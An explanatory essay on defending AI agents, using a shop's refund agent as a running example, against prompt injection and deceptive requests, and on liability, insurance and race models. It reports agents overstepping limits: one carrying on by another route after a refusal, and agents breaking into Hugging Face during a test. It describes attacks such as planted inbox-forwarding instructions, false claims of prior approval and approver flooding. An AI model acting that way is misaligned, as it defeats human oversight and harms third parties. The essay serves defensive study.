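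The guarantee against unauthorised actions means that untrusted text can't determine which consequential tool calls an agent makes, but it doesn't automatically cover the details of those calls. In the AgentDojo tests, the policies didn't check the origin of each argument, so a call based on trusted reasoning could still use untrusted content. That is sensible for the body of a message, but a company would need a stricter rule for an account number on a bill.

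These protections depend on correct labels and on trustworthy system instructions and tool descriptions. LaunchSafe's paper warns that FIDES, as deployed, treats data with a missing label as trusted. Neither system protects a person who reads a misleading summary and acts on it.

The designers also assume that the user is honest, which fits the refund agent worst because its user is the customer, who may be the attacker. If the shop labels the customer's messages as trusted, a liar can authorise a refund, but if it labels them as untrusted, no customer can start one and the agent has little left to do. Information-flow control deals well with the courier's note, but to guard against a dishonest customer, the shop still needs the caps and the delivery date from its database.

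### Rules written by a language model

A shop can write the permissions for a refund agent by hand, but a personal assistant's tasks change too often for people to write new permissions for each one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), which applies least privilege to individual tool calls, has a language model write them instead.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The policy model reads the request and permits only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the policy model proposes permission to read mail and post messages. After the agent looks up the right Slack account, the policy model limits the posting permission to that account. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this instruction fools the policy model, it may propose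 permission to send email as well.

Progent checks that last step with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. The solver works out whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones forbid. If so, the update needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker deceives the policy model. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

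Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the software automatically approve every expansion of the agent's permissions in that test. The solver could flag an expansion but not stop it, so the low rate was mainly due to GPT-4o, which wrote tight rules and seldom let planted text loosen them. The first set of rules, which the model wrote before reading any outside text, cut attack success to 2.5% when no later changes were allowed. Refusing every expansion was safer than approving them all, but somewhat reduced utility. Attack success fell to zero when a person reviewed every set of rules, but the team assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never grant unrestricted use of the tool for sending money.

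On a second benchmark, the model-written rules cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely matched those of harmless ones. Hand-written rules stopped those attacks too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises both options, arguing that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand and that a model that updates policies is poorly protected if prompts are its only defence. It suggests having a separate model, isolated from the agent, check each update.

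In June 2026 the LaunchSafe team published a re-test that used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write its rules. Averaged over three runs, attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. The team then disguised the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping the policy model would permit it. Attack success went down to 2.6%. This drop may be due more to the attack than to the defence, because the politer wording probably also made the agent less likely to obey.

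In this setting, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The re-test was small, with eight user tasks from each of three environments, and in one environment the attack never worked even without a defence. LaunchSafe sells agent security tools, and the paper had not been peer reviewed. The paper supports the claim that Progent can work with a weak model. It is still unknown whether Progent would stop a strong attacker, particularly one who reaches the goal using only calls the rules already allow.

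When a language model writes the policy, the enforcement is exact but the rules may be wrong. Progent partly addresses this by letting a company write a few fixed rules that override anything the policy model produces. The shop could set its £50 and 20-a-day limits this way, in software that keeps the running total, and let the model write the rest. A bad rule from the model could then allow unnecessary refunds, but only within those limits.

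Few companies sell agents that work like this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that they largely lack the exact enforcement that researchers propose. Most ask the user to approve an action, and often the only alternative is to let another language model decide.

### Asking a person

Human confirmation is a guardrail that can also fail. Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands. A manager at the shop should do better with only five refunds a day to review, but even a very good reviewer has trouble with an attacker who can keep asking. If the manager catches 90% of fraudulent requests, each decision is independent, and a refusal has no consequences, an attacker who tries three times has a 27% chance of getting at least one request approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* recommends limiting how often an agent may ask and locking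 it out after refusals. It notes that these measures reduce the attacker's chances but don't make the reviewer any better at judging requests.

Evidence from ordinary use suggests that many people barely review an agent's permission requests. By Anthropic's count in August 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the requests altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code, compared with 93% in an earlier post by Anthropic, is weaker evidence of carelessness because most requests are probably safe.

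Smaller studies found similar habits. Of the 16 people in a user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used "Always Allow" just to make requests go away, and three read the requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them, usually because the user had turned on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the request gave the user too little information. For example, someone who approves a command to run a setup script may not know what the script does.

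Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of that difference must come from users rejecting plans that are merely unsatisfactory, but it suggests that people read the plans. Approving a plan once also interrupts people less than approving every step. However, the agent writes its plan before it has read everything, and a problem may be in something it reads later.

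Developers have responded mostly by asking users for permission less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, and OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot adopted the same approach. The paper observes that every such remedy in commercial use either treats more actions as trusted or depends on someone configuring the sandbox correctly.

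Anthropic went further and replaced most approvals with auto mode's classifier, which *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced as a research preview. In October 2026, two months after auto mode started to become Claude Code's default, the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Auto mode ignores users' broadest advance approvals, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier.

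To support the change, Anthropic used a language model to grade harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect different users or different work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

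A classifier approves actions faster than a tired person and, according to Anthropic's figures, often more accurately, but it brings back the uncertainty that fixed limits avoid. It makes more sense to use the classifier for the many small decisions and people for the few that exceed a limit. The shop's manager would then see a refund request only if it was for more than £50 or if twenty refunds had already been made that day. The screen should show the delivery date, price and earlier refunds from the shop's own records, since a deceived agent may write a convincing explanation. The payment system should then pay exactly the amount the manager approved.

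A refusal also has to stop the agent from getting the same result another way. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent carry on by another route, and was unsure whether it still respected the boundary. If the manager refuses a £300 refund but the agent can issue six £50 refunds the next morning, the refusal has only delayed the payment. The software needs to block further refunds on that order until the manager lifts the block.

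## Why no fixed rule stops every deceptive request

Suppose the shop's head of returns may waive the 30-day limit, and an email to the refund agent says she has done so for a kettle that broke on day 47. If the email is true, the agent should refund the customer. But a fraudster could write the same email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued in May 2026 that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests.

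### Five parameters of a request

Their vocabulary comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy. For example, landlords expect tenants to disclose their finances, and this violates nobody's privacy as long as the information is shared only as the norms of renting allow.

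Whether a transfer of information is appropriate depends on five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may be shared). Nissenbaum illustrates the transmission principle with a video camera in a public place. Passers-by could always see one another, but they can't see who is watching through the camera.

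Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five parameters to what agents do. In their account, an attacker supplies a false value for one parameter, chosen so that the action would be appropriate if the value were true. The email about the kettle offers five opportunities:

| Parameter | Claim in the email | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The approval comes from the head of returns | A fraudster made it up |
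| Receiver | She meant the refund agent to act on it | She sent it to a clerk, who still had to check the photos |
| Subject | It concerns this customer's order | She approved a refund for somebody else |
| Type of information | It is a final decision | She only asked for a second opinion |
| Transmission principle | She may waive the limit and has done so | She has no such power, or hasn't used it |

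Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is about personal information, so applying it to a £40 payment is questionable. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that research on language models often applies the theory without its basic tenets. Their criticism doesn't affect the argument about deception, which requires only two situations that look the same to the agent.

### The argument in steps

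1. In the honest case, the head of returns has approved the refund and a colleague emails the agent about it. The agent should pay.
2. In the fraudulent case, she has approved nothing, and a fraudster sends an email that the agent can't distinguish from the colleague's. The agent should refuse.
3. The agent has no other way to find out about the approval. It has the same information in both cases, so any rule it follows produces the same response.
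4. If the rule is to pay, the fraudster gets £40. If the rule is to refuse, the honest customer doesn't get a refund that the shop has agreed to.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call this argument informal, but the November revision of their paper includes a short proof. Let p be the probability that the agent pays when it receives the email. Then:

P(pays the fraudster) + P(refuses the honest customer) = p + (1 − p) = 1

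At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. Choosing at random only divides the errors differently.

When a fraudulent request looks the same as an honest one, a more capable model can tell them apart only if it finds a clue that a weaker one missed, such as a date that doesn't fit. The fraudster then needs a better forgery. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to filters such as PIGuard and PromptArmor, since nobody can tell from a command's text whether its source was authenticated. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) likewise concludes that a filter has to check whether an action serves an authorised objective.

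*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives a separate impossibility proof, based on geometry rather than missing information, for defences that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. If such a defence leaves safe prompts alone and makes only small changes to prompts similar to them, some prompts on the border between safe and unsafe must pass through unchanged. The proof doesn't apply to a filter that rejects every prompt scoring above a threshold, because that filter doesn't meet the second condition. The filter would still face Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's problem, because both versions of the email would get the same score.

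Their proof doesn't account for how often each case occurs or what each error costs. Suppose one such email in twenty is fraudulent, each fraud costs the shop £40, and each wrongly refused customer costs it £5 in complaints and lost business. Paying every time costs £2 per email on average and refusing every time costs £4.75, so paying is the sensible policy even though it lets every fraudster through. But if fraudsters discover the policy, they will send more emails, and once more than one in nine is fraudulent, refusing becomes cheaper.

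### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested filters on 4,200 pairs of emails generated by a language model. In one pair, a finance coordinator reminds Alex that an expense form is due today. In the attack version, the coordinator claims that Alex's assistant "has been pre-cleared" to send confirmations, although Alex has asked only for a summary of the inbox. In the harmless version, Alex has asked the assistant to send any confirmations due today, and the coordinator merely invites it to send one. Both versions mention the assistant, so a filter can't detect the attack by looking for that word.

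Meta's Prompt Guard filters scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a filter rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless email. A perfect filter scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the filter tended to rate the harmless emails as more suspicious than the attacks.

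*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Prompt Guard 2 as a detector of explicit jailbreak techniques, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, and reports an AUROC of 0.98 for the larger version on Meta's private English test. The low scores on the paired emails don't contradict that result, because Meta didn't build the tool to detect false claims of permission. They do mean that a company relying on Prompt Guard alone would have almost no protection against such claims.

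A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in practice. On Meta's test, the original Prompt Guard scored 0.987, slightly higher than its successor. But with the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless text, the original caught 21.2% of attacks, while its successor caught 97.5%.

The paired emails are better evidence that these filters are weak than that the impossibility argument is right. All the claims of prior permission in the dataset are false, and the harmless emails contain none. A new filter could score very well by learning to flag every such claim, but it would then block genuine ones in real use. A direct test of the argument would need pairs of identical emails, with the claim true in one and false in the other, which a filter that reads only the email could not tell apart.

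### Training on commands doesn't settle claims

Training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't stop every attack either. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) takes an ordinary task, such as giving an omelette recipe, and adds an unrelated question about yoga to the material supplied with it. The model is then trained to prefer a reply that gives the recipe over one that answers the planted question. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this reduced the success rate of static attacks on AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9%, and the largest loss on any of eight utility tests was 2.7 percentage points. But an adaptive attack on a simpler benchmark still succeeded 47.1% of the time.

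Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model with a safety-trained one on the paired emails. Each model should have sent nothing under the restrictive instructions, because the user hadn't authorised any replies, and should have replied under the permissive ones. The researchers conclude that current safety training may make agents worse both at withholding unauthorised replies and at sending authorised ones.

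One plausible explanation is that the training teaches a model to ignore instructions in outside text. A claim that the user has already given permission isn't an instruction, so the training doesn't help with it. A polite invitation to confirm is an instruction of sorts, but the user may want the agent to follow it. Training can also teach a model the wrong rule. Chen and colleagues' older recipe always put the planted instruction last, so the model learned to ignore whatever came last, including the user's own request, and completed only 6.2% of AgentDojo tasks. Varying the planted instruction's position largely fixed this.

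The newly trained model could still process text that looks like an instruction, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. When Chen and colleagues asked for paraphrases of sentences that contained commands, it gave correct ones 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the untrained model. They also state that their method can't protect an agent that has to work out for itself which text to trust, as an assistant must when it reads about a supposed approval.

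Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacks succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios against one email assistant that had been told not to ask its user before sending. But in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attempts to impersonate an authority or the user succeeded only 3.4% of the time. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment in which planted comments falsely claiming that code had passed an audit didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

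### Getting more evidence

The proof assumes that the agent has the same information in both cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that if a trusted source tells the agent whether the refund is appropriate, the proof no longer applies to that pair of cases. In the earlier example, phoning the head of returns would be the cheapest policy if the call cost less than £2.

Clearer instructions can prevent some errors. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rates fell to zero and 12%, respectively. Many mistakes therefore come from underspecified tasks, and the impossibility argument doesn't show that these are inevitable.

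A record of earlier requests can help too. In another test, a user delegated a type of work in vague terms, and the agent later received a request outside the scope of that work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests with no history and 7.0% after a series of legitimate ones. Gemini 3 Pro improved less, from 32.2% to 24.2%. But an attacker who can influence the early requests can use them to make a later one look normal.

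For approvals, the shop can replace the email with an authenticated record. The head of returns would approve order 1182 for £40 in a separate system, and the payment software would pay only if the details matched. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, tying each approval to one exact action stopped attackers from substituting another action, reusing an old approval or using one beyond its scope. Without that tie, all three attacks worked every time. Flooding a simulated human approver with requests still worked 45% to 60% of the time.

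Proof of identity alone can't stop every deceptive request. Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, points out that existing systems establish who is acting and with what delegated authority, but don't prove that a particular request satisfies the policy in its context. The head's login shows that she approved the refund, but not that the kettle is broken, and she may have believed the same false story the customer told the agent. The shop could ask for a photo, which the customer could fake, or for the kettle itself, which would cost more to collect and inspect. Each added check stops some lies, but it may cost more than the fraud it prevents.

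Information-flow control avoids some of these judgements but not the trade-off, because an untrusted source may hold information the task needs, as *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) observes. With the £1,000 daily cap, the shop can afford to believe some liars, so it doesn't have to determine who is honest.

These replies narrow the argument to a conditional claim. If an honest request and a feasible attack still look the same after all the checks, any policy must get at least one of them wrong some of the time. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that such a pair exists in every deployment. An agent that only reports delivery dates from the shop's own database may never encounter one, but a refund agent almost certainly will, as long as customers can lie about broken kettles more easily than the shop can check.

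### What a safety standard can require

This makes zero successful attacks a poor requirement for a safety standard. A refund agent can meet it by refusing everybody, while a useful one may be unable to meet it without unreasonable trade-offs. Testing also can't confirm that an agent meets it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) cites an authorisation system that stopped all 879 attempts in a public bounty under a restrictive policy. Even if those attempts were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3%. The system also isn't designed to defend against deceptive content, so the result doesn't apply to the fraudster's email.

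A limit on losses is easier to write and check. The standard could require the shop to state the most its agent can pay out before a person intervenes, counting refunds, vouchers and price changes together. An inspector could then read the payment software's rules and try to exceed the limit. For harms that can't be measured in money, the standard could limit a quantity such as the number of customer records the agent can open in an hour.

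The standard can also require the agent to pass a test against an adaptive attacker, with a fixed number of attempts and a maximum success rate. The test should include honest requests that closely resemble the attacks, with a separate limit on how many the agent may refuse. Testers should let the agent use any checks it will have once deployed. If they gave it identical honest and fraudulent payment emails and no way to verify them, the rate at which it paid the fraudulent ones and the rate at which it refused the honest ones would add up to 100% however good it was, and the test would measure only how often it pays.

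Claims about human approval need similar precision. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a fictional firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The auditable version of this claim covers only emails with attachments. A separate authorisation server must have issued a matching grant for each one, naming the recipient and containing a digital fingerprint of the attachment. One email passes because the server's log confirms the grant. Another has only a confirmation in the agent's own chat interface, and that exception disproves the firm's claim for the month, provided the log is complete. The records can't show whether the person who approved the first email understood it.

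Finally, a standard can set how quickly a company must detect a wrongful action, stop the agent, reverse what it can and tell the people affected. A company can't undo a leak of customer records, so a standard should limit what the agent can disclose much more tightly than what it can refund.

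## What competition, liability and insurance reward

A safety standard for agents achieves little unless companies have a reason to meet it. That reason can be financial if customers prefer safer agents, courts make companies pay for the harm their agents do, or insurers charge more when guardrails are weak.

### The case for leaving standards to the market

Developers know their own systems better than any official does and can change them faster. When Apollo Research got attacks past the filter in Anthropic's auto mode, Anthropic gave the filter more context and cut its miss rate. If a law had specified the filter's design, legislators would have had to amend it before Anthropic could make that change.

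Failures can also drive away a developer's customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) summarises the standard economic argument that buyers who know how safe a product is, and care about it, avoid unsafe products or pay less for them. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has a reason to protect its reputation. Many buyers of agents are banks and other businesses with security staff, who should be harder to mislead about safety than ordinary shoppers.

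Developers already publish test results that their rivals' customers can read. Anthropic's results put Claude Opus 5 well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to improve, whatever the law requires.

BBB National Programs' *Agentic AI* makes a similar case for industry codes, arguing that they adapt faster than statutes and better suit narrow problems, such as a dispute between two companies' agents. It also predicts "trust-based market advantages" for businesses if governance goes well. The organisation promotes industry self-regulation and gives no sales figures to support the prediction, so it isn't evidence that these advantages exist. The paper accepts that self-regulation can't replace public oversight.

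### What buyers can't see

A shop comparing two refund agents can give each a hundred ordinary refunds and count the mistakes. It can't easily organise a large attack competition against them, so it has to rely on published figures, which depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, looked immune in a coding environment but not when it operated a graphical interface. If buyers can't tell a strong guardrail from a weak one, they won't pay more for the strong one, and the developer that built it has higher costs and the same sales.

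Independent certification could solve this if buyers could trust the certificates. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 500 firms offering AI assurance in the UK, few if any of them with national accreditation. Certificates also vary in what they require. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, calls for reliability testing but sets no pass mark, while AIUC-1, a standard for agents, requires products to meet benchmarks in quarterly tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) maintains AIUC-1, sells insurance for agents and employs the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, but its praise for certification and insurance still deserves some caution.

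A developer may also lose sales by taking the time to build and test a guardrail. Askell and colleagues explain that the first company to market can secure scarce staff and data, and can win customers who later find it costly to switch. They acknowledge that followers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. The argument applies only where being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

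Even well-informed buyers have little reason to pay for the protection of strangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, though nothing Hugging Face had bought exposed it to them. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that caused it.

### A guardrail that costs 10

Suppose a guardrail would cost a developer 10 and prevent expected harm of 16. The developer would bear 4 of that harm, through lost business and repairs. It doesn't adopt the guardrail because it would spend 10 to save only 4, even though society as a whole would be better off by 6.

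Suppose 5 of the remaining 12 falls on customers and 7 on strangers. Customers who understood the risk perfectly would pay up to 5 more for the safer agent, which still leaves the developer 1 short of covering the guardrail's cost. If liability instead raises the developer's share of the harm to 12, the guardrail pays for itself.

| Situation | Developer's benefit | Developer's cost | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
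| No liability, uninformed customers | 4 | 10 | No |
| No liability, perfectly informed customers | 9 | 10 | No |
| Liability raises the developer's share to 12 | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| Same liability, but victims recover only half of the added 8 | 8 | 10 | No |
| Full liability, but delay also costs the developer 3 in sales | 12 | 13 | No |

The successful case assumes that victims notice the harm, can trace it to the developer and can afford to sue. It also assumes that courts award the full loss, that the developer has the money to pay, and that the developer estimates the harm correctly in advance. With these numbers, the developer breaks even only if victims recover at least three-quarters of the added 8. The lost sales in the last row may go to a rival, in which case they are a cost to the developer but not to society.

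The assumption that a developer can pay for the harm it causes is weakest for rare disasters. An expected harm of 16 could be a 1% chance of losing 1,600. If the developer's assets are worth 500, its expected liability can't exceed 5, even if the courts work perfectly, so it won't spend 10 on prevention.

### Why a race can reward carelessness

The example covers one developer at a time, but a developer's choice may also depend on its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster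 with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so when e = 1 the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The gain is therefore εse/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives:

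s = μ / (en), or complete safety if this exceeds 1

When the importance of skill (μ) and the enmity between teams (e) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and cause a disaster half the time. Five teams choose 0.2 and cause one 80% of the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety. The risk also falls as μ grows, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

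Knowledge of capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and is also 67% if all capabilities are public. In the public case, a leader with a close rival has little room for precautions. Contrary to what the five-team example suggests, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak team that takes chances is less likely to win.

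The model contains no customers, courts or later products, and the race happens only once. It shows how competition could erode safety, but it leaves out too much for its percentages to be used as estimates of how likely that is among companies that sell refund agents month after month.

### Reputation and repeated dealings

Askell and colleagues describe safe development as a collective action problem, meaning that every company would prefer all of them to be careful but each gains from being careless. They ask when a company would still choose to be careful. Let p be the probability it gives to its rival being careful. Being careful pays if:

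p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

A developer has more reason to be careful when it trusts its competitor to be careful too. The other ways to encourage cooperation are to raise the developer's payoff for being careful or lower its payoff for being careless, either when the competitor is careful or when it is careless.

Suppose a careful company earns a = 3 if its rival is also careful and b = 0 if the rival is careless, while a careless company earns c = 4 if its rival is careful and d = 1 if the rival is also careless. If the rival is careful with probability p, being careful earns 3p on average and being careless earns 3p + 1, so being careless always earns more. If buyers leave a company that is less safe than its rival, reducing c to 2, being careful earns more when p is above one half. If courts instead fine a careless company 2 whatever its rival does, being careful earns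 more at any p.

Repeated competition can encourage companies to be careful, even if the payoffs in each round stay the same. Suppose a careless company gains 1 today, but its rival responds by being careless in every later round, and the first company loses 2 in each of those rounds. Restraint is then worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one in three after each round. But each company has to notice when the other is careless, which is hard for the same reason that buyers struggle to compare guardrails. Retaliation in this game also harms the public, because the rival retaliates by becoming less safe itself.

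Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies also gain from being early to market, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and customers together make safety failures expensive. This is stronger evidence that companies can compete safely than that reputation alone is enough to make them do so.

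*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the most developed reply to the race models. In its model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm can slow down, watch its rival and speed up again.

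Two equal firms earn more by advancing only as fast as safety research than by racing forever if the disaster risk from racing is greater than the growth they would give up by slowing down. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Slowing to that pace would give up ten percentage points of growth, so it is better only if racing carries a risk equivalent to more than 10% a year. Even then, both firms may race because each expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, either outcome is possible when the risk is intermediate, and racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high.

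Hidden progress makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found information dangerous because they modeled a single race, where news of a close rival tempts the leader to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react to each other, so they need to know whether their rival has slowed down. This is closer to how frontier developers compete. However, the firms in this model hold back only because a disaster would destroy their own profits. A leak of a shop's customer records wouldn't do that, so the model gives little reason to expect restraint over everyday harms.

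There is little experimental evidence on this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half. Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the preregistered prediction, raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe move. In exploratory analysis, people were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. If companies behave the same way, heavier penalties alone may do less than the arithmetic in the guardrail example predicts. But the players were individuals in a stylised game, and their unsafe moves put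 only themselves at risk.

### What buyers actually pay for

Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. In another, more than 90% wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These results suggest that businesses worry about agents and want reassurance. Neither survey measures whether a buyer would choose a more expensive agent because it resisted more attacks, and people often say they will pay for things they later don't buy.

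Lawyers now advise buyers to put guardrails in their contracts. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) recommends caps on transactions, limits on how often an agent may act, least privilege, and logs detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did. It also suggests listing the actions that need a person's approval and stating who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. A shop could use such terms to hold its supplier responsible if the agent exceeds the £50 refund limit. The advice doesn't show how many buyers ask for these terms or how many suppliers accept them.

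Companies can also use contracts to pass the risk to someone with less control over it. JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses from its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A client can't inspect or retrain the bank's agent, and may not have the bargaining power to refuse these terms.

The banks that restricted their own agents' credentials after the Hugging Face break-in gave up some convenience for safety. That is better evidence that buyers value safety, although the banks were protecting their own systems. To show that the market rewards safer agents, a study would need to compare the prices or sales of otherwise similar products that differ in independently measured robustness. Even the best contract between a shop and its supplier only divides the loss between those two. A stranger whose data the agent leaks gets nothing from it unless the law gives them a claim.

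### Who pays under European law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives some victims such a claim. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Software counts as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that a company that sells somebody else's product under its own brand can be liable too.

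Liability under the directive is strict. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts consider cybersecurity when deciding whether a product was defective. The manufacturer is also liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A hacker's exploitation of a vulnerability doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a developer can't escape a claim by blaming whoever wrote the prompt injection.

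The victim still has to show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Since no useful refund agent can stop every deceptive request, one successful attack can't be enough to prove a defect. A court might compare the agent's failure rate with that of similar agents, or ask why it had no spending limit. Much of the evidence will be in the developer's test records, and the directive lets courts order companies to disclose it. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), a court applying Germany's new act presumes a defect if the defendant disobeys such an order, and can also order suppliers and software providers outside the case to disclose what they hold.

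The directive covers software but leaves out much of the harm that agents can do. Only people, not companies, can claim, and they can claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for lost money alone. If an agent deletes somebody's family photographs or mishandles a heating system and starts a fire, the owner may have a case. A shop that pays out a fraudulent £40 refund, or a customer whose agent sends their savings to a thief, has to rely on contracts or other laws.

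Liability rules also vary by place and date. Spain was still at an early stage of implementing the new EU product liability directive in late October 2026, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and older products will stay under the 1985 rules for about another ten years. Italy has gone further than the directive in some respects. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets anyone harmed by an AI system seek disclosure of evidence and sue the responsible party's liability insurer directly. The decree also creates a presumption of causation, which the defendant can rebut. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software as a product.

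The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving agents, some of them during testing. The product liability directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents were being tested and the victim was a company. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over reviving the proposal. A Green member of the European Parliament argued that a dangerous product does not count as innovative.

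### Negligence in the United States

Mayer Brown describes US regulation of AI as a patchwork of state laws and sector-specific rules. When an agent does harm, liability will often depend on negligence, which courts decide case by case. Trout and colleagues explain that courts apply the Hand formula, under which a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. In the guardrail example, the precaution costs 10 and prevents 16 in expected harm, so a fully informed court would find the developer negligent for leaving it out.

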